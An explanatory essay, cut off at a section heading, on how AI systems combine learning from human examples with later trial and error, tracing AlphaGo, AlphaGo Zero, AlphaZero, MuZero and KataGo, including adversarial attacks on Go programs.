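# Learning from human data first and from trial and error afterwards: from AlphaGo to reasoning models

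## Why would a learning system start from human examples?

A machine-learning system can learn a skill by copying people who already have it, or by trying things and keeping what works. Several of the best-known AI systems do both, in that order. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human players and then improved by playing against itself. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn to predict text that people wrote. Those known as reasoning models then practise on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check.

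Starting with human examples seems natural because people also learn this way. Schaal (1996), in *Learning from Demonstration*, observed that humans rarely try to learn a task from scratch, and take their first strategies from instruction or from watching others. But *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from random play, saw no human games and became the stronger player. After that result, it was no longer obvious what AlphaGo had gained from human games.

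Both ways of learning train a *policy*, the part of a system that gives each possible action a probability. In a Go position, the policy might put 30% on one corner point and 2% on another. *Imitation* trains the policy to predict what a person did next. Given a position from a recorded game, training raises the probability of the move the player chose. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage in making a language model, is also imitation. After the words "the capital of France is", training raises the probability of "Paris", and this repeats over trillions of words and word fragments.

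*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher reward becomes more likely. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of reception. The signal bars show how good the present spot is, but not where to find a better one or even which way to walk. Many systems also learn a *value function*, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation, for example that Black has a 70% chance of winning from the current position. In *self-play*, a system produces its own training games by playing both sides, as AlphaGo Zero did from its first random move. A *verifiable task* is one whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests.

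### One number at the end

The two methods differ most in how much guidance each step of behaviour receives. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put both into a single formula that makes the difference plain. Each update moves the system's parameters in the direction

weight × ∇ log π(action | situation),

where π is the policy and ∇ log π is the change that makes the action more probable. In imitation the actions come from the human record and the weight is always 1, so every move in a game and every word in a document acts as a separate correction. In reinforcement learning the actions come from the system's own attempts, and the weight depends on the reward.

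Often the reward arrives only once, after the last step. In the simplest version of the method, that number becomes the weight for every action in the attempt, including the mistakes. The system therefore needs many attempts to sort out which actions deserved the credit. If the reward is zero, the weight is also zero, and the system doesn't change after that attempt.

### Twenty steps with ten choices each

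Suppose a task takes 20 steps with 10 choices at each, and only one of the 10^20 possible sequences earns a reward. A system that guesses blindly would need on the order of 10^20 attempts to get its first reward, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second. If a teacher says "right" or "wrong" after each step, the system needs at most 10 guesses per step, or 200 in total. If the teacher demonstrates the whole task, the system sees all 20 correct actions and doesn't need to guess.

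A *sparse reward* is one that untrained behaviour almost never earns. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) studied a simple example, a "blind cliff walk" with two choices at each step, one of which sends the walker over the edge. If the walk has N steps, ordinary reinforcement learning takes on the order of 2^N random steps to reach the reward. They then used one demonstration to provide starting points for training, rather than having the system copy it. Training started near the end of the demonstration, where a single correct action earns the reward, and the starting point moved back as the system learned to complete the rest of the walk. With this method, the running time grew only with the square of N.

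The same method worked on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. From one demonstration that scored 71,500 points, the system learned to score 74,500. So a demonstration can greatly reduce the search needed, even when the policy isn't trained to imitate it.

Rewards can be even harder to find in other tasks than in Montezuma's Revenge. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) reports tasks on which standard methods can run for billions of steps without a single non-zero reward. Language models can have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs in real software. The training method compared several attempts at the same bug, so when all of them failed, there was no difference to learn from. When the run stopped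 after 146 training steps, it was stable, but the average reward was flat and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Such a model has already been pretrained on human text, so starting that way does not guarantee that rewards will be frequent enough to learn from.

Even imperfect imitation can make success much more likely. In the 20-step task, a policy that picks the right action half the time completes the whole sequence about once in a million attempts, while one that is right nine times in ten completes it about once in eight. Learning from this start is still trial and error because, as Barto and Dietterich point out, trials do not have to be random and can draw on a lot of knowledge, so long as nobody can foresee their results. *Bootstrap* is a common name for an initial stage of imitation that makes later trial and error workable.

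### Where the example breaks down

Real tasks are seldom as unforgiving as the one with 10^20 sequences. Many offer partial rewards, which provide some of the guidance that examples would. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) tested this in *KlaskTron-IL*, using a simulation of Klask, a tabletop game in which players steer pegs with magnets from under the board. They trained systems with and without an imitation start, rewarding either goals alone or goals plus partial credit along the way. When only goals counted, the imitation start cut the share of rounds that ended in a blunder, with a peg in a goal, from 34% to 13%. When the system also received partial credit, the imitation start had no detectable effect.

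This matches the pattern expected from the arithmetic, although the evidence is limited. Each condition had five training runs, and much of the gap under the goals-only reward comes from two bad runs among the five without imitation.

A task may also have many good solutions. If 10^12 of the 10^20 sequences earned the reward, random guessing would need about 10^8 attempts to find one, which a fast simulator could manage. Rewards are even easier to find in competitive games, because one of two equally bad players usually wins. Self-play can therefore supply a usable reward from the start of training, however long the game is.

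The 20-step example and Salimans and Chen's cliff walk both assume that each step must be learned separately. But a neural network can generalise, applying what it learned in one situation to similar ones. *Player-1* (2026), a paper on a model that plays video games, gives some idea of the effect. With practice fixed at 25,600 episodes, success on a set of Minecraft tasks rose from 39% after training in two game environments to 52% after training in sixteen.

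Imitation relies on generalisation too, and its generalisation can fail badly. A demonstration shows the right action only in situations the demonstrator reached. Sohm and colleagues trained a Klask policy on 27 minutes of human play, and it learned to follow the ball. But once a collision had knocked its peg into a region the human players had not visited, it could not recover and drifted to the wall. More data did not fix the problem in a related test, where the demonstrations came from a trained program instead of people. Training on sixty times as many demonstrations made the policy better at predicting the program's actions but did not bring its actual play any closer to the program's.

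This is one reason to follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which lets a system practise in the situations its own mistakes create. The Minecraft results in *Player-1* fit that account. Imitation of demonstrations reached 18% success, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model (a model fresh from pretraining) levelled off at 17%, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning reached 52%. The comparison covers only one training budget, and a longer run from the base model might have narrowed the gap.

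### What counts as human input

People give a learning system *demonstrations*, which are records of what somebody did or wrote. They also define the *task*, including its rules, rewards and test questions, and they may provide *judgements of quality* on what the system produces. What people can provide depends on the skill. Barto and Dietterich note that most people can read handwriting but cannot say how they do it, so they can give examples but not instructions. Hardly anyone can run a national power grid well, but people can score an attempt.

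"Discarding human data" usually means discarding the demonstrations but keeping other human knowledge. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo Zero used no human data or knowledge beyond the rules of the game, and then list the knowledge it did use: the full rules, which the program used to simulate moves ahead; a scoring method; a network shaped to fit the 19-by-19 board; and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its meaning.

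*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attributes the model's success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than to large-scale human annotation. But the questions and the verifier are also human input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks does not need human feedback. This is true in the sense that people don't have to judge the model's answers, but they still provide the answer key.

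Human judgements matter most where nobody can write down the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it was unclear what formula would reward one. People instead spent about an hour comparing pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and choosing the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to backflip using those predictions as its reward.

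Judging a task is also easier than demonstrating it, because a judge only has to recognise a good outcome, not know how to achieve it (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). But a judge can compare only what the system happens to do, so judgements may not help it find a good outcome it hasn't yet reached. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a system to play Montezuma's Revenge, with a program standing in for the human judge, it made no progress from judgements alone but improved once they added demonstrations.

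### What "necessary" could mean

Calling imitation a necessary start might mean that no other route exists, even in principle. A single success from scratch (from random parameters, with no human data) is enough to refute that claim for a given task. Even in the 20-step task, blind trial and error eventually finds the rewarded sequence.

A more modest claim is that starting from human examples is the only way to learn a task within a given budget of time, computing and money. Whether this is true depends on how rare the first reward is, how much of the budget each attempt uses and how large the budget is. An attempt uses less in a simulated board game than on a physical robot. Faster computers, better search or rewards that are easier to earn can make an impractical task routine, so a claim of this kind needs to specify a date and a budget.

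The last possible reason applies to *goals that people define*. A program can learn to win at Go without seeing a person play because the rules determine who wins, but what counts as natural English depends entirely on the habits of English speakers. Copies of a system that started from nothing might develop a usable language among themselves, but it would not be English, however much computing power they had. Information about such a goal has to come from people. It is less clear that it has to come as demonstrations to imitate, since judgements or well-made tasks might provide the same information.

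The question about AlphaGo and the reasoning models is therefore whether a system can still learn the same task without human demonstrations, how much more search it needs, and whether the goal still makes sense without a record of what people do. Go allows a fairly clean experiment, because the human games are a separate collection that researchers can leave out. Human text is much harder to remove, because it contains worked examples of reasoning as well as the language the questions are written in and many of people's opinions of one another's answers.

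## What did AlphaGo learn from human games?

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. A player has about 250 legal moves on each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences of moves. Chess, with about 35 moves per turn over 80 turns, has about 10^123. No computer can search more than a tiny fraction of the sequences in either game, so a program has to choose which continuations to examine and when to stop.

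*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used neural networks for both the policy and the value function. The program can mostly ignore moves to which the policy gives a very low probability, which narrows the search. It can also stop after some turns and use the value function to estimate who will win, instead of playing on to the end. If the policy left five candidate moves per turn and the program looked 20 turns ahead, about 10^14 continuations would remain. AlphaGo examined only a small sample of the plausible continuations.

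Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs already narrowed their search with policies trained to predict human experts' moves, and they played at a strong amateur level. But those policies were simple pattern-matchers, and researchers widely believed that a good value function for Go was out of reach.

### Predicting human moves

The human data came from KGS, an online Go server. It consisted of about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the server's scale. The policy network learned from them by the ordinary imitation update,

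∇ log π(a | s),

where a is the move the human player chose in position s. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors, the network predicted the human move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen before. The best published result from other groups was 44.4%.

The network with the 57.0% score was too slow to be much use in a search. It averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match program used a smaller network that took 5 milliseconds and correctly predicted 55.4% of moves. The slower network won 69% of games against the smaller one when both chose moves without any search, but only 5% when each guided a search.

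The match program's policy network, trained only to imitate human moves, played respectably even without search. It won 55% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ranked 2 dan on KGS.

The team also trained a much cruder model of human play, the *rollout policy*, on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, fast enough to play out whole games during a search.

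### Learning to win

A policy that predicts human moves well also predicts human mistakes. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that their goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them". The team therefore copied the imitation policy's parameters into a second network, the self-play policy, and continued training it by reinforcement learning on complete games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponents kept it from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

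The only reward was the result of the game, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move the network had made, the update was

z × ∇ log π(a | s).

This method, known as *policy gradient*, weights each move by the result of the game, whereas imitation gives every move a weight of 1. Silver and colleagues ran it for 1.28 million games, which took one day on 50 processors.

The self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. Without search, it won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi, set to simulate 100,000 continuations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

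The single day of self-play that produced this large gain began with a network that already played sensible games after three weeks of imitation. The 2016 paper reports no run of this stage from random parameters, so it does not show how much longer self-play would have taken without the human start, or whether this particular method would have worked at all.

### Why human games made a poor value function

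Ideally, a value function would give the winner under perfect play, which nobody knows for Go. The team settled for predicting the winner when the self-play policy plays both sides. They trained a value network v with the update

(z − v(s)) × ∇ v(s),

which raises the estimate for a position when the result was better than predicted and lowers it when the result was worse.

The 160,000 KGS games provided only 160,000 results to train on, because all the positions in a game share the same result. Each game has about 180 positions, and consecutive ones differ by a single stone. The network memorised how particular games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

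The team solved this problem with self-play, which could supply as many separate games as training required. They generated 30 million games and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training data and 0.234 on new data, so the network was no longer relying on memorization.

Human play still influenced these games. The imitation policy played the opening moves of each game, up to a randomly chosen turn. The program then made one completely random legal move, and the self-play policy played the rest. The value network was trained on the position just after the random move, so it learned to predict how self-play would end from positions reached mostly through human-style moves.

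Later work also suggests that the human games were more suitable than they first appeared. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues trained a single network on the KGS games to predict both the next move and the winner, giving the winner prediction a low weight. This kept the network from memorising the games, and it predicted results substantially better than the 2016 attempt had.

### How the search combines the networks

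AlphaGo chose its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. "Monte Carlo" refers to an older method of judging a position by finishing the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side wins. Each finish is called a *rollout*.

Every branch of the tree stands for a move a in a position s. It stores the number of visits so far, N, the average evaluation of the positions reached through it, Q, and a *prior*, P, which is the probability the policy gave the move before any search. Each simulation has four steps:

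1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest Q + u, where u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. It may add the new position to the tree, using the policy network to give each legal move there a prior.
3. It evaluates the position as V = (1 − λ) v + λz. Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout, and λ is 0.5, so both count equally.
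4. It goes back along the path, adding 1 to each visit count and including V in each average.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The policy narrows the search through the bonus. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, but one has a prior of 40% and the other 2%. The first move's bonus starts out twenty times as large and takes 19 visits to fall to the second's starting level. The search can therefore still explore a move with a low prior later, and it shifts away from a move with a high prior if that move keeps leading to bad positions.

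With this guidance, AlphaGo needed to examine far fewer positions than older programs. The version that beat Lee Sedol examined about 100,000 moves a second, according to Okun's report on a May 2017 talk by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 100 million a second.

### The weaker player was the better guide

AlphaGo played better when the imitation policy supplied the priors for its search than when the self-play policy did, even though the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

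The search procedure makes this plausible. A policy playing on its own loses little by putting 95% of its probability on one good move. In a search, however, all the other moves share the remaining 5%, and the program may run out of time before it discovers that one of them was better. Strong human players often disagree about the best move, so a network trained to predict their moves has to spread its probability over several candidates, which training only to win does not require.

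But this explanation is a guess, which the paper introduces with "presumably". The paper doesn't report how large the difference was, or whether a self-play policy with its probabilities deliberately spread out would have done as well. The result shows that imitating people gave this search better priors than this form of self-play did, but not that diverse priors can only come from people.

The value network, by contrast, worked better in AlphaGo when it was trained on the self-play policy's games than when trained on the imitation policy's games. A position's value depends on how the game turns out under strong play, so a stronger player's games are better training data.

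As a result, the self-play policy contributed to AlphaGo's matches only through the value network. The networks that proposed moves and played the rollouts were both trained on human games, so AlphaGo still used what it had learned from people every time it chose a move.

Silver and colleagues also measured how well AlphaGo played with parts missing. They reported the results on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

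| Version of AlphaGo, on one machine | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network (simple pattern-based priors instead) | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |

Among the versions that still used search, the one without the policy network had the largest drop in rating, 813 points. That figure overstates the value of the human games, because a far simpler kind of policy replaced the network. A fair test would have used an equally large network trained on something else. The last row also shows that imitation was far from enough, since the policy network alone rated nearly 1,400 points below the complete program.

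The search could also overrule AlphaGo's human-trained policy. The best-known example is move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol, which commentators first took for a mistake. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, says AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. The move shows that learning from human games did not confine AlphaGo to moves people would play. Fan Hui goes too far, though, when he describes its decisions as unencumbered by human tradition, because the program took its first suggestions from human games.

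### Why the team began with people

According to the 2016 paper, AlphaGo started with human moves because imitating them provides "fast, efficient learning updates with immediate feedback". Self-play, by contrast, gave only one result per game.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, David Silver called the human data "an expedient step" that let the project go faster than it might have from self-play alone. The data also helped the researchers understand their own system, because it let them test how well a deep network could read a Go position, which was then an open question, without having to solve reinforcement learning at the same time. If a network trained by self-play had played badly, they would have had trouble telling whether the network or the training method was at fault. Silver said the team knew human data might not be the long-term answer.

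### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee

The program in the 2016 paper, later known as AlphaGo Fan, beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 the following March, relied more on its own games. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo Zero paper that AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including search, rather than by the self-play policy alone. These games were a better guide to how a position would turn out under strong play. The team repeated the process several times, using each improved value network to produce stronger games for training the next. They describe this as "an initial step" towards learning from a blank slate.

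AlphaGo Lee was much stronger than AlphaGo Fan, with a rating of 3,739 to 3,144, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 97% of games. But it also had larger networks, longer training and faster hardware, and the paper does not separate the effects of these changes from that of the new training games. According to Okun, its training still included human games.

AlphaGo still had serious gaps. Silver told the podcast that in around one game in five, it would misjudge a position for tens of moves, which the team called a "delusion". This happened in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, which Lee won after a sequence AlphaGo had not predicted. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says the remedy was more trial and error rather than a special fix. The team collected 100 positions that had caused delusions, and AlphaZero, a later program that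 learned without human games, learned to judge all of them correctly.

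## What happened when AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games?

AlphaGo's self-play began with a network that could already play like a person. AlphaGo Zero's began with random parameters. It used a single network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and the only inputs were the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it was. For a position s, the network computes

(p, v) = f(s),

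where p gives a probability to every move and v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

### Training on its own search

The algorithm repeats a short loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network's p supplies the priors and its v evaluates new positions, with no rollouts.
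2. The search returns to promising moves more often than to poor ones. The program converts the visit counts into a set of probabilities, π, and chooses its move from them.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. Each position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

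Step 4 minimises the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If v is 0.4, the penalty is 0.36 after a win and 1.96 after a loss.

The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. Suppose the search spent 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on one move and 400 on another, so that π is 75% and 25%. If the network had given those moves 10% and 60%, the term would be about 1.85, compared with 0.56 if it had matched π exactly.

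The last term adds up the squares of all the network's parameters, θ, and multiplies the sum by a small constant, c = 0.0001. It discourages extreme parameter values, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The term with π trains the network to imitate the program's own search. The search provides a separate target for each position, whereas policy gradient had only the result of the whole game. So the program used no human examples but kept the move-by-move guidance that makes imitation efficient.

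### Why the loop works from random parameters

At the start, p and v are close to meaningless, and a search guided by them is hardly better than guessing. But one side still wins each game, so v can learn from the results. It can soon learn, for example, that a player who has lost most of their stones usually loses. Late in a game, some simulations also reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules, without the network.

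Once v is slightly better than chance, the search can avoid moves that lead to bad positions. Its choices are then better than the network's first suggestions, and training the network on those choices improves its suggestions. The next search starts from these better suggestions and can improve on them again.

The loop could still get stuck if the network gave a good move almost no probability, because the search would hardly ever try it. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of each game, it also chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, rather than always playing the most visited one. Each new network then played 400 games against the best one so far, and took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

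### Three days, then forty

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days, during which it played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

AlphaGo Zero also had a new network design, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the human games. To measure the new design's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition in which blocks of layers add corrections to their input, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead should win about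 99.9% of games, so the new design alone could explain a very lopsided score.

A second run, also starting from random parameters, used a network with twice as many residual blocks. It lasted about 40 days, produced 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, almost as high as AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144 with a search spread over 176 graphics processors.

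### The same network, trained on people

For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues used the network they had trained to predict both moves and winners from the KGS games. It had the same design as the three-day network and nearly the same loss, with π set to 1 for the move the person had played, so the two networks differed mainly in whether their training examples came from human games or self-play.

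The human-trained network started out stronger, and it predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it had not seen before, better than any earlier system. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. All the networks were also tested on professional games that none of them had trained on:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
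| Trained on human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games played Go worse than the self-taught networks, though it was better at predicting professionals' moves. Even so, the self-taught networks, which had never seen a human game, chose the professional's move about half the time. This suggests that much of expert play follows from the rules and the aim of winning.

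The paper contradicts itself about the last column. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but the prediction errors they report show the opposite.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" concludes that learning without human data takes "just a few more hours" than learning from human games and ends in much stronger play. The experiment supports this when self-play alone is compared with imitation alone. It did not test imitation followed by self-play, the combination AlphaGo had used.

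### AlphaGo Master had a human start and the new algorithm

AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that combination. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same network design, reinforcement learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it began training by imitating human games. In the final tournament, its rating of 4,858 was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's, and it lost their 100-game match 11–89.

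So a program trained without human games can become stronger than one that started from them, even when both use the new algorithm. But starting from human games did not stop Master from going far beyond human play, as its record against professionals shows.

The human start may not be what made Master weaker than AlphaGo Zero, because the two differed in other ways too. Master kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and its handcrafted inputs, which are facts about the position that people had chosen for the network. The rollouts may have weakened Master if their rough estimates diluted the more accurate ones from a much better value function. Silver and colleagues report no version of Master with the human start alone, or of AlphaGo Zero with the handcrafted inputs and rollouts added.

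Training time is a less likely explanation. AlphaZero, the next program in the series, took eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. Master and AlphaGo Zero both trained for about 100 times as long, or roughly a month, according to a footnote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). But this figure is approximate, and one run of each program can't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

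### What AlphaGo Zero was still given

The program still had the rules, a scoring method and the symmetry of the board. Human scoring systems rely on players having settled the boundaries of their territory, which random players don't do. The team therefore trained the program with Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any final position, and stopped games after 722 moves. It also used the board's symmetry to turn each position into eight equivalent training examples.

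The team also tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. They retuned the settings for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run.

Because of the tuning, the 40-day run benefited from experience gained before its first random game. This experience came from self-play rather than from human records, but it took extra computing that the 40 days do not include.

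The team removed a rule, common in earlier Go programs, that stopped a player from filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Filling them is nearly always a terrible move, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid it.

### Beginners' lessons in a different order

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new variations more often.

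AlphaGo Zero learned one basic tactic, the *ladder*, surprisingly late in training. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to escape, and the same threat repeats one step further along. The pattern can zigzag across the whole board, and the outcome may depend on a single stone at the far end. People learn ladders early because nearly every move is forced, which makes a long sequence easy to follow. AlphaGo Zero's search had no shortcut for following forced moves and had to divide its simulations among many possible moves.

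Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tested an open reimplementation of AlphaZero on 100 ladder positions throughout training. According to an extract in *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a thread on a Go forum, its handling of ladders improved overall but got worse for a time after the researchers reduced the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment. The system still made mistakes late in training, even when the researchers raised the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations. Facebook AI (2019), where the team worked, wrote that the system "never fully masters" ladders.

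So a program can achieve superhuman results without having learned everything a beginner knows. Self-play mostly trains it on whatever decides games between copies of its current version, and a tactic that is easy for people may be difficult for a network and its search.

### AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo

AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It did not use the symmetry of the Go board, and its search settings were the same in every game except for the amount of random noise. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random parameters. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. During training, it discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings.

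In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that AlphaZero won without exploiting symmetry. However, it trained on 21 million games, more than four times as many as the three-day version, and the extra self-play may have made up for not exploiting symmetry. AlphaZero did not play the stronger 40-day version.

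MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced the rules used in the search with a network that learned to predict the consequences of moves. The network converts the current position into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. Given a possible move, it computes the next hidden state, and from that it predicts good replies and the likely winner. The network is trained only to make those predictions accurate, so the hidden state doesn't have to correspond to a picture of the board.

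MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. Its learned model also worked well when the search ran for 10 seconds per move, 100 times as long as in training. A conventional game program still applied the rules by listing the legal moves in the actual position, carrying out the chosen move and declaring the winner. MuZero learned how Go works from games played under those rules, much as AlphaGo Zero had learned strategy without being shown any.

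These programs needed a great deal of computing. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in eight hours, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run would have taken a single TPU about 41 years, and that ELF OpenGo's would have taken a single graphics processor about 74 years. Wu's program, KataGo, overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, equivalent to 1.4 years on one. It also started from random play, without human games, and played 4.2 million games in training.

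Part of the roughly fifty-fold saving came from getting more information out of each game. KataGo's network learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board, as well as who would win. If it lost a game because it misjudged one corner, the error in that corner showed up directly. In shorter test runs, training without these extra predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo also searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns, which provided good moves to learn from, and moved quickly on the rest to finish more games.

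Wu also put some human knowledge of Go back into KataGo. Its inputs mark stones that a ladder can capture, so the network doesn't have to detect them itself. Without these and other Go-specific aids, training took about 1.55 times as long, so they account for only a small part of the fifty-fold saving.

KataGo shows that the amount of computing needed to learn Go without human games depends heavily on the method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for self-play on a small computing budget, but warns that techniques that save computing in Go may not do so in chess.

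### The positions that self-play missed

Even a much stronger self-play program can have weaknesses that an ordinary player could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves because it was meant to find KataGo's mistakes rather than copy its play. It started from random parameters, partly to encourage it to explore unusual strategies.

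The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

The opponent tricks KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

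People can use the same trick. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used encircling attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other leading programs.

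Self-play may explain this weakness. If a network misjudges ring-shaped groups, both players in its training games misjudge them in the same way. Neither player exploits the mistake, so the network rarely gets a result that would correct it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration in this way.

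They also tested a competing explanation, that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. This kind of network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might fail to track a group round a large ring. The researchers used self-play to train a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games. The convolutional design is therefore unlikely to be the cause, although the weakness could still come from neural networks in general rather than from self-play.

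Adding the missing positions to training is not enough either. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from encircling positions. The original attack stopped working, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that used a larger ring and won 56% of games against a KataGo network from May 2024. They also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final defender, then beat that defender in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. It won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. The variations of the attack look similar to a person, but the networks did not reliably apply what they had learned from one to the next.

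It is unclear whether human games would have prevented the problem, because neither paper compares otherwise matching programs that did and did not start from human games. Many people had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they exposed it with an opponent trained specifically to find it. Encircling traps may therefore be rare in human games too. If so, imitation would have given the network few examples to learn from.

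## In which other games and worlds can a system start from nothing?

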